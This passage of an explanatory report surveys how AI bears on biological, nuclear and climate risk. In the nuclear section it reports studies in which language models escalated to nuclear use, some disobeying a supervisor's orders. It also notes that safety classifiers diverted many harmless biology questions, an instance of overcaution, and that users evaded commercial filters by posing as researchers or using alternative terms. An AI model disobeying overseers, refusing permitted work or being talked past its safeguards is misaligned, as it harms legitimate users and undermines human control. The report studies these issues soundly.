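These judgements rest mostly on tests of what a model can do. Turner (2026) reviews such tests in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* and asks how far their results are from an estimate of real-world risk. Even a perfect test of an AI model couldn't show how many people want to use it for an attack.

### Developers' safeguards

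AI companies try to stop attackers from getting the help their models give scientists. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each released models with extra protections because they couldn't rule out serious misuse. By August 2026, Anthropic had reported that its Claude Fable 5 model could give a malicious user significant help unavailable elsewhere.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes smaller AI systems, called classifiers, that check requests to Fable 5 and its answers. When a classifier detects a risky biological task, it sends the request to a less capable model. At launch, the classifiers diverted almost all biology questions, including many harmless ones about symptoms or test results. An update in August reduced these diversions by about 85%, but questions on virology, toxicology and the design of molecules were still diverted. Fable 5 was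 therefore of little use to the professional biologists who might develop treatments.

Anthropic's answer is to give selected scientists a less restricted version of its model. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that these two November releases share an underlying model. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations doing biomedical research must apply for Mythos 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company vets applicants and by default keeps Mythos data for 30 days to check for misuse. Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% on a test of designing proteins that attach to a chosen target, up from 79.1% for Mythos 5.1.

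Restricted access tilts the balance towards defenders if attackers can't get a similar model elsewhere, which may not remain true. Bengio and colleagues note that users can remove safeguards from open-weight models, which anybody can download and run. They also report that users have got past the filters on some commercial models by claiming to do legitimate research or using alternative terms.

Vetting doesn't guarantee good intentions either, since some worrying work comes from real scientists. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, discusses five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have helped develop biological weapons. Anthropic blocked the work voluntarily, and Gounder objects that no law required it to. Another company might have missed the work or chosen not to act.

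### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

The RAND report that Guerra led recommends nine overlapping measures, including limiting access to dangerous information and materials and watching for signs of misuse. It also treats pandemic preparation as a deterrent, since an attacker who expects governments to contain an outbreak quickly has less reason to start one.

One of the cheaper measures is for companies that make DNA to check who is ordering it and what it could do. AI can make checking the DNA itself faster and more accurate. A simple program that compares orders with a list of known dangerous sequences may miss an unfamiliar one, but an AI model could estimate what that sequence does. AI could also handle routine orders so that human experts have time for the doubtful ones.

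AI can't make every supplier take part in screening, and researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center note that American rules still don't bind them all. If nine of ten suppliers screened their orders, an attacker who chose one at random would have a 90% chance of being stopped, but one who tried all ten might get the order filled. The refusals could still expose the attacker if suppliers reported them to one another or to the police.

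Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study expected that combining screening with safeguards on AI models would remove most of the added risk of an epidemic. The two measures work on different stages of an attack, so an attacker who gets round one still has to get past the other.

### Finding an outbreak sooner

To find early signs of an outbreak, AI could compare far more hospital records, laboratory results and sewage samples than human analysts could. Small gains in time are valuable because outbreaks grow exponentially. If cases double every five days, officials who find an outbreak 15 days sooner face an eighth as many cases.

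But somebody has to collect the samples first. If a clinic tests nobody, or sends its results on paper two weeks late, a better model saves very little time. AI also has to raise few enough false alarms that officials keep paying attention. The Belfer Center researchers call current outbreak detection too reactive. Making it less reactive would require regular testing even when nothing seems wrong.

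The British government has started to pay for this kind of work. In October 2026 it announced the AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent non-profit whose first tasks are earlier detection and faster development of vaccines and treatments. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) says the government will provide £100 million. OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million more, mostly in computing power, credits for using their models and access to the models. The lab is too new to have results.

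### Designing vaccines and drugs

AI can help design medicines. Axios reported in August 2026 that Claude had designed proteins that attached to 14 targets, an important early step in making a drug. AI could also search existing medicines for one that works against a new virus, which would save some time because doctors would already know its side effects.

Yet design took up little of the time needed to develop a vaccine even before AI became this capable. In January 2020 Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine about two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. American regulators authorised the vaccine that December. Testing it and preparing to manufacture it took nearly all of the time in between, so faster design by AI would have saved at most about two days.

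A vaccine trial has to wait for volunteers' immune systems to respond and for enough people to encounter the virus. AI may help researchers choose candidates that are less likely to fail, find volunteers and analyse the results. Factories then have to produce doses of consistent quality, and health workers have to deliver them to people who are willing to take them. AI might improve schedules and catch manufacturing faults, but vaccination would still need glass vials, refrigerators and nurses.

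The larger gain may come from doing the slow work before an outbreak. Researchers could use AI to design vaccines against whole families of viruses, test them for safety and leave only the final adjustments until a new virus appears. Bengio and colleagues also list antiviral drugs that work against many viruses. A government could stockpile such a drug without knowing which virus was coming, although it would have to pay for years of storage and might never need the drug. Regulators would also need to prepare, and the AI Biosecurity Lab plans to work with Britain's medicines regulator on how to regulate AI-designed medicines.

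### Protective equipment and clean air

Masks, filters and better ventilation reduce infection even when nobody has identified the germ. They can therefore protect people in the first weeks of an outbreak, before a vaccine exists. They would also help against an attacker who used AI to design an unfamiliar germ, as long as it spread through the air.

The effects of defences such as cleaner air and masks multiply. Suppose each infected person infects two others, so that one case leads to about 1,000 new cases in the tenth round of infection. If cleaner air cut transmission by 30%, each person would infect 1.4 others and the tenth round would have about 29 new cases. If masks also cut the remaining transmission by 30%, each person would infect 0.98 others and the outbreak would slowly die out, which neither measure would have achieved alone.

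AI probably has less to add here than in drug design. It could help engineers find better filter materials, design masks that fit more faces and work out which rooms in a building need more fresh air. But the main obstacle is manufacturing the equipment and installing it in a very large number of schools, offices and hospitals. Masks also have to be stored nearby when an outbreak starts, and people have to wear them. A government could begin all of this now with existing equipment.

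### Which side benefits first

Bengio and colleagues report substantial uncertainty about how much AI raises biological risk, and they do not conclude whether it favours attack or defence. They expect AI-assisted detection and drug and vaccine development to be an important protection, especially because current safeguards have so many limits. In cybersecurity, where the same AI can find a flaw for an attacker or for the person who fixes it, they describe the offence-defence balance as "critical but dynamic".

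Any sudden improvement in AI also gives attackers an early advantage, because one person can act on a chatbot's advice, while many protections need a large number of adopters. For example, if each infected person would otherwise infect two others, about half the population has to be immune before the outbreak starts to shrink. Cleaning indoor air requires decisions by the owners of thousands of buildings. However, very few people want to carry out an attack, and obtaining materials and doing laboratory work will slow them down.

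Some protections also need only a few organisations to adopt them. One AI company can install a classifier that covers all its users, and a DNA supplier that adopts better screening applies it to all its customers. Testing the sewage from one large airport can give warning of infections among travellers from dozens of countries. These measures could keep up with AI more easily than those that depend on the whole population, but most fail if an attacker finds one company that hasn't adopted them. Vaccines, masks and ventilation are harder to avoid in this way, but they take years to put in place, so governments would have to start on them well before AI makes the attacks they protect against possible.

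## Nuclear deterrence and decisions in a crisis

Nine states have nuclear weapons, and a chatbot can't supply the plutonium or enriched uranium that anyone else would need to build them. AI therefore affects the risk of nuclear war mainly by changing what those nine governments fear, what they believe is happening in a crisis, and how long they have to decide.

Deterrence depends on the second strike, which is retaliation by forces that survive an enemy's first attack. A state that is confident in its second strike can wait when it sees something alarming, because it could still retaliate later. Its rival knows this and has little reason to attack. But if a state doubts that its missiles would survive, its leaders may fire on a warning, before any enemy missile has landed, because they might lose the ability to retaliate if they wait. The rival may expect this and feel pressure to fire even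 sooner, so the two states could start a war that neither wants.

In RAND's *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018), Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn made an early case that AI could add to this pressure. They argued that AI could undermine deterrence even if nobody let a machine launch missiles, because leaders might believe that a rival could find and destroy their forces. In *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (2023), Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke described six pathways from AI to nuclear escalation.

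| Pathway | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| AI makes nuclear decisions | It authorises a launch or chooses targets without supervision |
| Leaders decide under more pressure | Faster fighting leaves less time to check a warning |
| AI runs supporting systems | A fault in a power grid or intelligence network disrupts nuclear command |
| AI degrades information | Leaders misjudge what a rival is doing |
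| AI helps hackers | Intruders disrupt nuclear command systems |
| Militaries use AI more widely | New abilities elsewhere upset the balance between rivals |

Maas and colleagues found few states seriously interested in the first pathway. In the other five, a person still decides whether to launch.

### Finding hidden missiles

States protect their second-strike nuclear weapons largely by hiding them in submarines and on trucks that move around. AI could help an attacker find them by searching satellite images, radio signals and other data much faster than human analysts can.

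Suppose a state has 100 mobile launchers, and an attacker has the same chance, p, of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that the attacker destroys all 100 is p^100.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | About 1 in 37,600 |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

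An attacker that improved from 90% to 99% would raise its chance of disarming its rival from almost zero to more than one in three. There would still be a 63% chance that at least one launcher survived, and one missile can destroy a city, so a leader would have to be reckless to attack in peacetime. A crisis is more dangerous, because leaders who expect war anyway may weigh those odds against the harm they would suffer if attacked first.

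Missile defence makes the attacker's job easier. If an attacker destroyed 90% of the launchers and its defences stopped 90% of the missiles fired by the rest, each launcher would have a 1% chance of getting a missile through. The chance that no missile got through would again be 37%. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) lists Golden Dome, the American plan for much stronger air and missile defences, among the signs that nuclear powers are choosing deterrence over cooperation.

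Assuming independence is unrealistic, though, because an attacker would probably track many launchers with the same satellites and software. Suppose the tracking system has a 99% chance of working perfectly and a 1% chance of failing completely. Each launcher still has a 99% chance of being destroyed, but the chance that none survives is 99% instead of 37%. In the other 1% of cases, all 100 survive, which would be a disaster for the attacker. Assuming independence therefore understates the chances of both a perfect strike and a complete failure.

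Finding the weapons is also difficult in practice. Maas and colleagues report an argument that machine learning will struggle to identify mobile launchers because nobody has enough reliable pictures of them to train it on. Submarines are even harder to find because they can stay underwater for months. If the state with 100 launchers also had one submarine at sea, and the attacker had a 10% chance of finding it, the chance of a perfect strike with 99% success against each launcher would fall from 37% to under 4%. All of Britain's nuclear weapons are on submarines, so a breakthrough in finding submarines would matter far more to Britain than to a state that also has missiles on land.

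Defenders can also use AI to design decoys, plan unpredictable routes and learn which signals reveal a launcher's location. Even modest success would help a lot, since lowering the attacker's success rate against each launcher from 99% to 95% would cut the chance of destroying them all from 37% to 0.6%. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon's argument that even superintelligent AI would struggle to overcome such countermeasures.

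The defender's advantage seems real and makes a successful disarming strike unlikely for now. But Rendall and colleagues point out that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis. A government can't easily inspect its rival's software to find out how well it tracks launchers, and has reason to assume the worst.

### Whether an alarm is real

Nuclear attacks are so rare that even a good warning system will produce mostly false alarms. Suppose the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million, and a warning system detects 99% of attacks and gives one false alarm every thousand days. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an alarm is real is

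(0.99 × 0.000001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.001) ≈ 0.1%

If AI made false alarms ten times rarer, the figure would rise to about 1%. Detecting every attack instead of 99% of them would hardly change it, because nearly all alarms occur on days without an attack.

In a crisis, the same alarm is more likely to signal a real attack. If the chance of an attack rose to one in a thousand per day, the probability that the alarm was real would be much higher.

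| | One false alarm per 1,000 days | One per 10,000 days |
|---|---|---|
| Peacetime | 0.1% | 1% |
| Crisis | 50% | 91% |

Better warning reduces the number of times anyone could start a war by mistake. But it also makes the remaining false alarms more convincing, especially in a crisis, when leaders are already inclined to believe them. The crisis figures may also be too high, because rivals who are moving forces and testing each other's defences would probably cause more false alarms.

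A second, independent system helps a great deal. If satellites and radar each gave one false alarm per thousand days, both would give one on the same day only about once in a million days. Even in peacetime, an alarm from both would have about a 50% chance of being real. But the benefit depends on the systems being independent, and a military could lose that independence without noticing if it used one AI model to interpret both sets of signals.

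It would also be hard to tell whether AI had made false alarms rarer. Ten thousand days is about 27 years, so a system as good as the one in the last column might give only one false alarm in an officer's career. Engineers would have to test it mostly on simulated attacks, since there are no recordings of real ones. Garcia (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, warns that systems trained on data can behave unpredictably in situations the data didn't cover, and a nuclear crisis would be such a situation.

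### Trusting the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. In September 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov resisted it when a satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. He judged the alarm false, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more. An officer today might find it harder to overrule a system that had been right for twenty years and produced a fluent explanation of its reasoning.

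How much this matters depends on two numbers:

risk of war by mistake = false alarms per year × chance that leaders act on one

Suppose AI made false alarms ten times rarer. The risk of leaders acting on a false alarm would still double if they became twenty times more likely to act on each one, but it would fall by four fifths if they became only twice as likely. Garcia expects commanders to rely more on AI recommendations as decisions speed up, but gives no measurements, and results from offices or cockpits may not apply to nuclear decisions. It is therefore unclear whether better warning systems will reduce the risk by as much as they reduce false alarms.

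### How long leaders have

AI can lengthen or shorten the time a president has to decide. If analysts needed eight minutes to assess a warning and AI did it in two, the president would have six more minutes to think or to telephone the other side. The extra time could also help advisers join the discussion. *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Arms Control Today, 2018) describes exercises and real alerts over the previous decade in which the president's key advisers often did not get word in time. Sometimes none joined the emergency call, leaving the president with only the head of Strategic Command, whose job is to explain the options for a nuclear strike.

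But leaders won't gain that time if they rush to keep up with a rival. AI could also speed up the conventional fighting that precedes a nuclear warning, so that leaders have to judge the warning while several other things are going wrong. Conflicts between nuclear powers can already move fast. In May 2025, a conflict between India and Pakistan escalated within days to Indian airstrikes deep inside Pakistan, according to Perry World House.

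Maas and colleagues add that leaders may rush under this pressure if they believe a rival's AI lets it strike within minutes, even if the rival has no such AI.

The time leaders have to decide also depends on whether their forces could retaliate after being attacked. A state with well-hidden submarines could wait even if an alarm had a 50% chance of being real, since it would still be able to retaliate an hour later. A state that expected to lose all its missiles would find it much harder to wait. AI that exposes hidden forces therefore makes false alarms more dangerous, even if it isn't part of the warning system.

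### Automatic retaliation

A state that fears losing its leaders in a first strike might automate its response. The Soviet Union built such a system, called Perimeter or "Dead Hand", late in the Cold War. Once someone switched it on in a crisis, it could launch the Soviet arsenal semi-automatically if its sensors detected signs of a nuclear attack and it lost contact with the Kremlin. A few human operators were still involved.

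An automated retaliation system could calm a crisis, because leaders who are sure of retaliation don't have to launch on a warning of attack. It could also launch by mistake, when officials would find it hardest to intervene. Rendall and colleagues think automation might appeal most to weaker states whose relative power is declining, which also have the most reason to fear a first strike.

Another attraction is bargaining power. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) argues that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes earlier experiments by Horowitz and colleagues suggesting that threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because people have less control over them. If a leader can't call off a launch, an opponent has less reason to think the threat is a bluff. But if two states both reasoned this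 way, their leaders would give up the ability to change their minds, which made it possible to end the Cuban missile crisis.

### Hacking and deception

Experts increasingly worry that hackers could get into nuclear command, control and communications, the network of sensors, links and command posts through which leaders receive warnings and give orders. An intruder might block a real order, fake one or corrupt the information leaders see. In 2023 Maas and colleagues found no evidence that states were systematically using AI for offensive hacking. AI has since become much better at finding and exploiting software flaws, so that finding now offers little reassurance.

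An intrusion can be dangerous even if it does no damage. Some satellites and command posts serve both conventional and nuclear forces, so a state that hacked one to gain an advantage in a conventional war might appear to be preparing a nuclear attack. Spying is also ambiguous, because an intruder who has entered a network to read messages could often use the same access to disable it. The victim has to guess the intruder's purpose, perhaps within hours and without knowing for certain who the intruder is.

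A third party could exploit that uncertainty. Maas and colleagues use the term "catalytic escalation" for cases where a third party provokes a nuclear war between two states by interfering with their command systems. AI-generated reports, recordings or images could have a similar effect if they convinced one side that the other had begun to mobilise. A forged video would probably not start a war by itself, since governments have other ways to check. It would be more dangerous alongside a false alarm or after an intruder had cut communications.

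Rendall and colleagues suggest that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already hacked its systems, so both sides would expect to win.

Defenders can use AI to look for flaws too, and they have some advantages over an ordinary software company, since they can keep the most important equipment off the internet and limit who touches it. However, nuclear command also depends on infrastructure the military may not control, such as electrical grids. As with missiles, a government that feared it had missed a flaw might feel pressure to act before its systems failed.

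### Language models in simulated crises

Officials already use large language models for national-security work, and several groups of researchers have tested what they would do or recommend in a crisis. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had each of five models play eight countries through a simulated 14-day crisis, choosing from 27 actions. They ran each simulation ten times. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reports that all five models were prone to sudden escalation, even to nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment with similar results from 12 newer models. Some disobeyed a supervisor's orders by launching nuclear strikes, and stronger reasoning ability didn't prevent this.

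Two more studies appeared in August 2026. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked models multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) asked models to advise a country on the last move of a game. The table compares these studies with Elbaum and Panter's own experiment and with Payne's, in which models played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers.

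| Study | Models | Size | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elbaum and Panter | 1 | 10 runs per setting | About 1 action in 400 at the standard setting |
| Payne | 3 | 21 games, 329 turns | Tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues | 8 | About 380,000 answers | Under 2% of answers on escalation |
| Touchent | 9 | 30 runs per condition | 0% to 100%, depending on the condition |

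In each turn of Payne's games, both models chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in nearly every game. Opponents backed down only 25% of the time after a nuclear move. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing.

All-out nuclear war was much rarer. It happened three times, and only once because a model chose it. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme move, which the game then escalated under a rule that occasionally did this at random to imitate accidents. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons far more often under a deadline, in all of those games compared with 17% of its open-ended ones.

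Jensen and colleagues found that models were more restrained about using nuclear weapons, but not about threatening to use them. Across 76 crisis scenarios, the share of answers recommending nuclear threats or use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. The average was 31% when the model was advising North Korea and 10% when it was advising the United States. Some of that difference may be sensible, since states have different nuclear policies, which the models sometimes cited in their reasoning.

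The answers were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues put every question to each model five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis questions. For 24%, the model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who wanted support for a nuclear threat could repeat the question until the model gave it.

Touchent designed the game so that launching a nuclear strike was the winning move. The opponent had no nuclear weapons and couldn't retaliate, and the instructions didn't mention civilians or ethics. When the country was already winning, GPT-5.2 still launched in every English run, while Claude Opus 4.6 never did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of English runs and in none with the same prompt in Japanese. Its rate rose to 93% when the English prompt also told it to reason in English.

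### What the games show about real decisions

All three of the 2026 studies tested GPT-5.2, and its behaviour varied widely between them. It recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of Jensen and colleagues' crisis questions, used tactical ones in 64% of its games for Payne, and launched in at least 93% of runs under each of Touchent's conditions. Part of the gap arises because the first figure is per question and the second is per game. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a 2% chance of nuclear use per turn would produce at least one use in more than a quarter of games. But most of the gap probably comes from the set-ups, which differed in whether the other side could retaliate, whether there was a deadline and what counted as winning.

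A model told that it is playing a game may be responding reasonably when it treats nuclear war as a move in that game. Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial. Some included a warning that the model's opportunity might not come again, which comes close to inviting escalation. Touchent chose the game format partly because several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. So none of these percentages estimates how often a model would recommend nuclear use in a real crisis.

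They are even weaker evidence of what leaders would do, since nobody tested whether a leader would follow a model's advice. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models'. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared models with people in a US-China war game without nuclear options. The models and people agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions, and the models failed to reflect differences in the players' backgrounds.

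Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, but also that luck may have made the human record in nuclear crises look better than it should. The models in these studies are older than the strongest ones of late 2026, which may behave differently.

Elbaum and Panter draw a more hopeful conclusion. They asked a small model with little safety training to consider ways to de-escalate before acting, which cut its average escalation score by 57%. Reducing the randomness of its answers cut the score by 48%. They argue that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. But their result came from one model, and if fifty words can make a model much more cautious, a different prompt can presumably make it less cautious, as Touchent's experience with a single added instruction also suggests. The experiments give good reason not to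 rely on a model's recommendation in a crisis without knowing who wrote the prompt.

### How AI could make a crisis safer

AI could also make a crisis more stable through the same mechanisms. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), says that AI can improve strategic warning but also create new vulnerabilities. A system that recognised a satellite launch or an unusual reflection of sunlight, rather than mistaking it for a missile attack, would spare leaders from having to decide whether to retaliate. Unlike a missile shield, a lower false-alarm rate in one country also makes its rival safer.

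Better intelligence could also reassure a state about its rival. AI might show that the rival's mobile missile units were out on a routine exercise, or that its bombers hadn't been loaded. But images of the missile units would also reveal their location, so a state that wanted to look harmless might still prefer to hide them. Intelligence about intentions and orders would reassure without exposing launchers, but it is harder to get and easier to fake.

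Rendall and colleagues suggest that advanced AI might be less prone than people to the emotions and errors that lead to miscalculation. It could list innocent explanations for a rival's behaviour when tired officials had stopped looking for them. But they note that it might also overlook things people grasp intuitively. An AI adviser that had to argue against launching might be safer than one that recommended a course of action, because a mistake would then cause a delay instead of a war.

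AI's most dependable benefit is probably in protecting a state's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, through better concealment of its forces, sturdier communications and fewer flaws in command software. A state that trusts this ability can risk doubting an alarm, whatever caused it. However, a rival could mistake some of this work for preparation to fight a nuclear war, and the benefit disappears if AI improves detection of hidden forces faster than it improves their concealment.

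### Pledges of human control

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects their statements up to July 2026. It lists none from Israel or North Korea.

| State | What it has said |
|---|---|
| United States | It will keep a human "in the loop" for informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use (May 2026) |
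| Britain and France | They will keep human control of all actions critical to informing and executing such decisions (2022) |
| China | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons (with the United States, 2024) |
| Russia | Human judgement plays a decisive role in the nuclear field (2026) |
| India | Nuclear decisions will remain under human control (February 2026) |
| Pakistan | It supports the principle and urges all nuclear-armed states to endorse it |

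China's joint statement with the United States covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, whereas the American, British and French pledges also cover "informing" that decision, which could include warning and intelligence. Under an American definition from 2012, a weapon has a human "in the loop" if a person must select and authorise its targets. A person "on the loop" can stop the machine but doesn't have to approve what it does. The nuclear powers haven't agreed on such definitions. Russia objects to putting "meaningful human control" into international agreements because the term has no clear meaning in law.

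The pledges would rule out a fully automatic launch if states kept them, but they leave much of the other danger in place. A president could have the final say and still have only three minutes to decide, one recommended option and an AI-written summary of evidence that nobody had time to check. The pledges also don't stop a state from using AI to search for its rival's launchers or break into its rival's command systems.

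Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (November 2026) argues that states must turn the broad principle into operational safeguards. These could include confirmation from two warning systems that don't share software, or a minimum consultation time before anyone presents a launch option. According to the Arms Control Association, as of July the major nuclear powers were holding no active talks on how to carry out or enforce the principle.

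New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document. Perry World House still thinks that AI in nuclear systems may be easier to agree on than other nuclear or AI issues, and has started a project to find measures that both Beijing and Washington might accept. Verification will be difficult, because inspectors can count missiles but can't easily tell how much a president relies on a computer. But a state could adopt many of the safeguards alone. A second check on its own alarms, for example, would make it safer even if its rival did nothing.

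## Energy use, emissions and climate risk

Dangerous warming builds up over decades from billions of ordinary uses of energy, whereas a nuclear war or a pandemic can start with one decision or accident. AI therefore affects climate risk mainly by changing how much carbon dioxide (CO2) the world emits. AI's own emissions are easier to estimate than its effect on everyone else's, which could be much larger. Neither estimate is enough by itself to determine how much AI changes the chance of a climate catastrophe.

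### The electricity AI uses

The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that data centres, where AI models run, used about 485 terawatt-hours (billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025. Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, reports that the IEA's latest *World Energy Outlook* projects about 1,000 terawatt-hours by the end of the decade. AI is the main reason for the rise, and the IEA expects AI-focused data centres to use three times as much electricity in 2030 as in 2025.

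If each extra kilowatt-hour causes 0.4 kg of CO2, the rise adds

515 billion kWh × 0.4 kg per kWh ≈ 0.2 billion tonnes of CO2 a year

The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* projects world emissions of 43.3 billion tonnes this year, including those from deforestation. The growth of data centres would therefore add about 0.5% to the world total. AI causes most but not all of that growth, so AI's contribution would be somewhat smaller.

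The assumed 0.4 kg of CO2 per kilowatt-hour is reasonable. The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025) gives the IEA's estimate that data centres' electricity caused 180 million tonnes of CO2 a year. Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, which works out at 0.43 kg per kilowatt-hour. New supply will probably be a little cleaner, since the IEA expects data centres' emissions to rise by 70% while their electricity use doubles, so the increase would be nearer 0.15 billion tonnes than 0.2 billion. Even if coal supplied every extra kilowatt-hour, at roughly 0.9 kg each, the increase would be about 1% of world emissions.

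Regions vary widely around the average. Kitson reports that by 2030 natural gas will supply around 60% of the electricity for American data centres, coal will supply nearly half of the electricity for Chinese AI centres, and renewables will supply around 70% in the European Union.

These figures cover electricity but not the emissions from making chips and constructing buildings. In *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, Ye, Tol and Wang (2026) found that estimates of data centres' emissions around 2020 ranged from 38 to 330 million tonnes, mainly because researchers disagreed about what to include.

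Forecasts beyond 2030 are much less certain. Between 2025 and 2026, the IEA raised its forecast for data centre emissions in 2035 from 300 million tonnes to about 350 million. The energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, but people are also giving AI harder tasks. Making a video or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as answering a simple question.

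### Potential savings in other industries

AI can cut emissions by helping other industries waste less energy. PC Gamer quotes the IEA's 2025 estimate that existing AI applications could save 1.4 billion tonnes of CO2 in 2035 in energy-using sectors such as industry and transport. Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025) gives the IEA's broader estimate, a saving of about 5% of all energy-related emissions that year. A quarter of the 1.4 billion tonnes would be enough to offset the IEA's projected data-centre emissions for 2035.

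The IEA's estimates assume that uses of AI that already work somewhere spread widely. RiEnergia, an Italian energy publication, describes how sensors and AI could let existing power lines carry up to 175 gigawatts more, which would cut emissions only if the lines carry more wind and solar power. In industry, adjusting processes with AI could save more energy than Mexico uses. Across the economy, the IEA estimates that AI could save 13 exajoules a year by 2035, or 3% of the energy that consumers and businesses use.

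These estimates cover existing applications, so they leave out anything AI has yet to discover, such as a cheaper battery material or a way of making cement with less CO2. Such a discovery could outweigh all the savings above. But a new cement, like a new vaccine, would still have to pass safety tests after it was designed, and it would then have to replace the output of thousands of existing plants.

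All of this is technical potential, and the IEA says companies and governments would have to overcome several barriers to realize it. Energy companies told the IEA that the largest was a lack of digital skills. AI also often has too little data to work with, because open-data policies cover only 10% of the world's electricity use.

Evidence that AI has already produced savings is weaker than the number of studies suggests. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill, 2026) reviewed 523 studies of AI and the environment and found that 82% were positive about its effects. Among studies of a single application, 92% were positive, but engineers often design such applications to help the environment, so their success shows little about AI as a whole. Only 11% of the studies looked at wider effects, such as changes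 in people's behaviour, and 53% of those were positive.

### Rebound effects and fossil fuels

When a machine becomes more efficient, using it becomes cheaper, so people may use it more, which economists call a rebound effect. *Expert Assessment* (2025) distinguishes direct rebound, in which people use an efficient AI system more often, from economy-wide rebound, in which AI changes what a whole economy makes and consumes. The IEA gives the example of people abandoning public transport for self-driving cars. If software cut a car's energy use per kilometre by 10% but its owner drove 15% further, the car's total energy use would rise by 3.5%.

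AI companies' own energy use has also grown despite rapid gains in efficiency. *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (2026) cites Google's claim that it cut the energy for a typical text prompt 33-fold in a year, but the company also said that AI's growing demand for energy could make its emissions harder to reduce. AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) argues that better chips and algorithms have enabled this growth instead of limiting it. That is plausible, but some of the growth would have happened anyway because the models also became more useful.

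AI can also make fossil fuels cheaper. *Tackling "AI against sustainability"* (2026) cites an industry analysis that found AI and other digital tools can reduce the cost of producing oil and gas by 10–20%. Oil and gas together cause roughly 20 billion tonnes of CO2 a year. If lower costs led the world to burn 1% more of them, that would add 0.2 billion tonnes, as much as the expected increase from data centres. Nobody knows whether the effect is that large, because taxes, producers' decisions and the spread of electric cars also affect how much oil people burn.

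American developers are building gas plants next to data centres because connecting to the grid takes too long, and the IEA thinks 15–27 gigawatts could be running by 2030. The sum above already includes their emissions, but the plants could keep running for decades. At 0.4 kg per kilowatt-hour, 27 gigawatts running constantly for 30 years would emit about 2.8 billion tonnes, roughly what the world now emits in 24 days.

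### Faster economic growth

If AI makes the economy grow faster, people will buy more, including things that take energy to make. The IEA estimates that this could raise world energy demand by 1–4% in 2035. The potential energy savings were about 3%, so it isn't clear whether AI would raise or lower energy use overall. The IEA also finds that energy policies and technologies matter much more than any extra growth from AI.

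Ye and colleagues looked further ahead by adding AI to DICE, a well-known model of how the economy and the climate affect each other. Without AI, growth in income per person slows to 1.8% a year in the model. If AI affects growth about as much as earlier computers and communications technology did, income per person grows by 2.1% a year. If AI resembles an industrial revolution, growth reaches 4.1% a year by 2100.

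| Change in 2100 due to AI | Like earlier computing | Like an industrial revolution |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions from computing (billion tonnes a year) | +9.9 | +40.4 |
| Emissions from wider economic change | +12.8 | +21.2 |
| Savings from AI applications (the remainder) | −8.3 | −12.3 |
| Net change in emissions | +14.4 | +49.3 |
| Extra warming | 0.1°C | 0.8°C |

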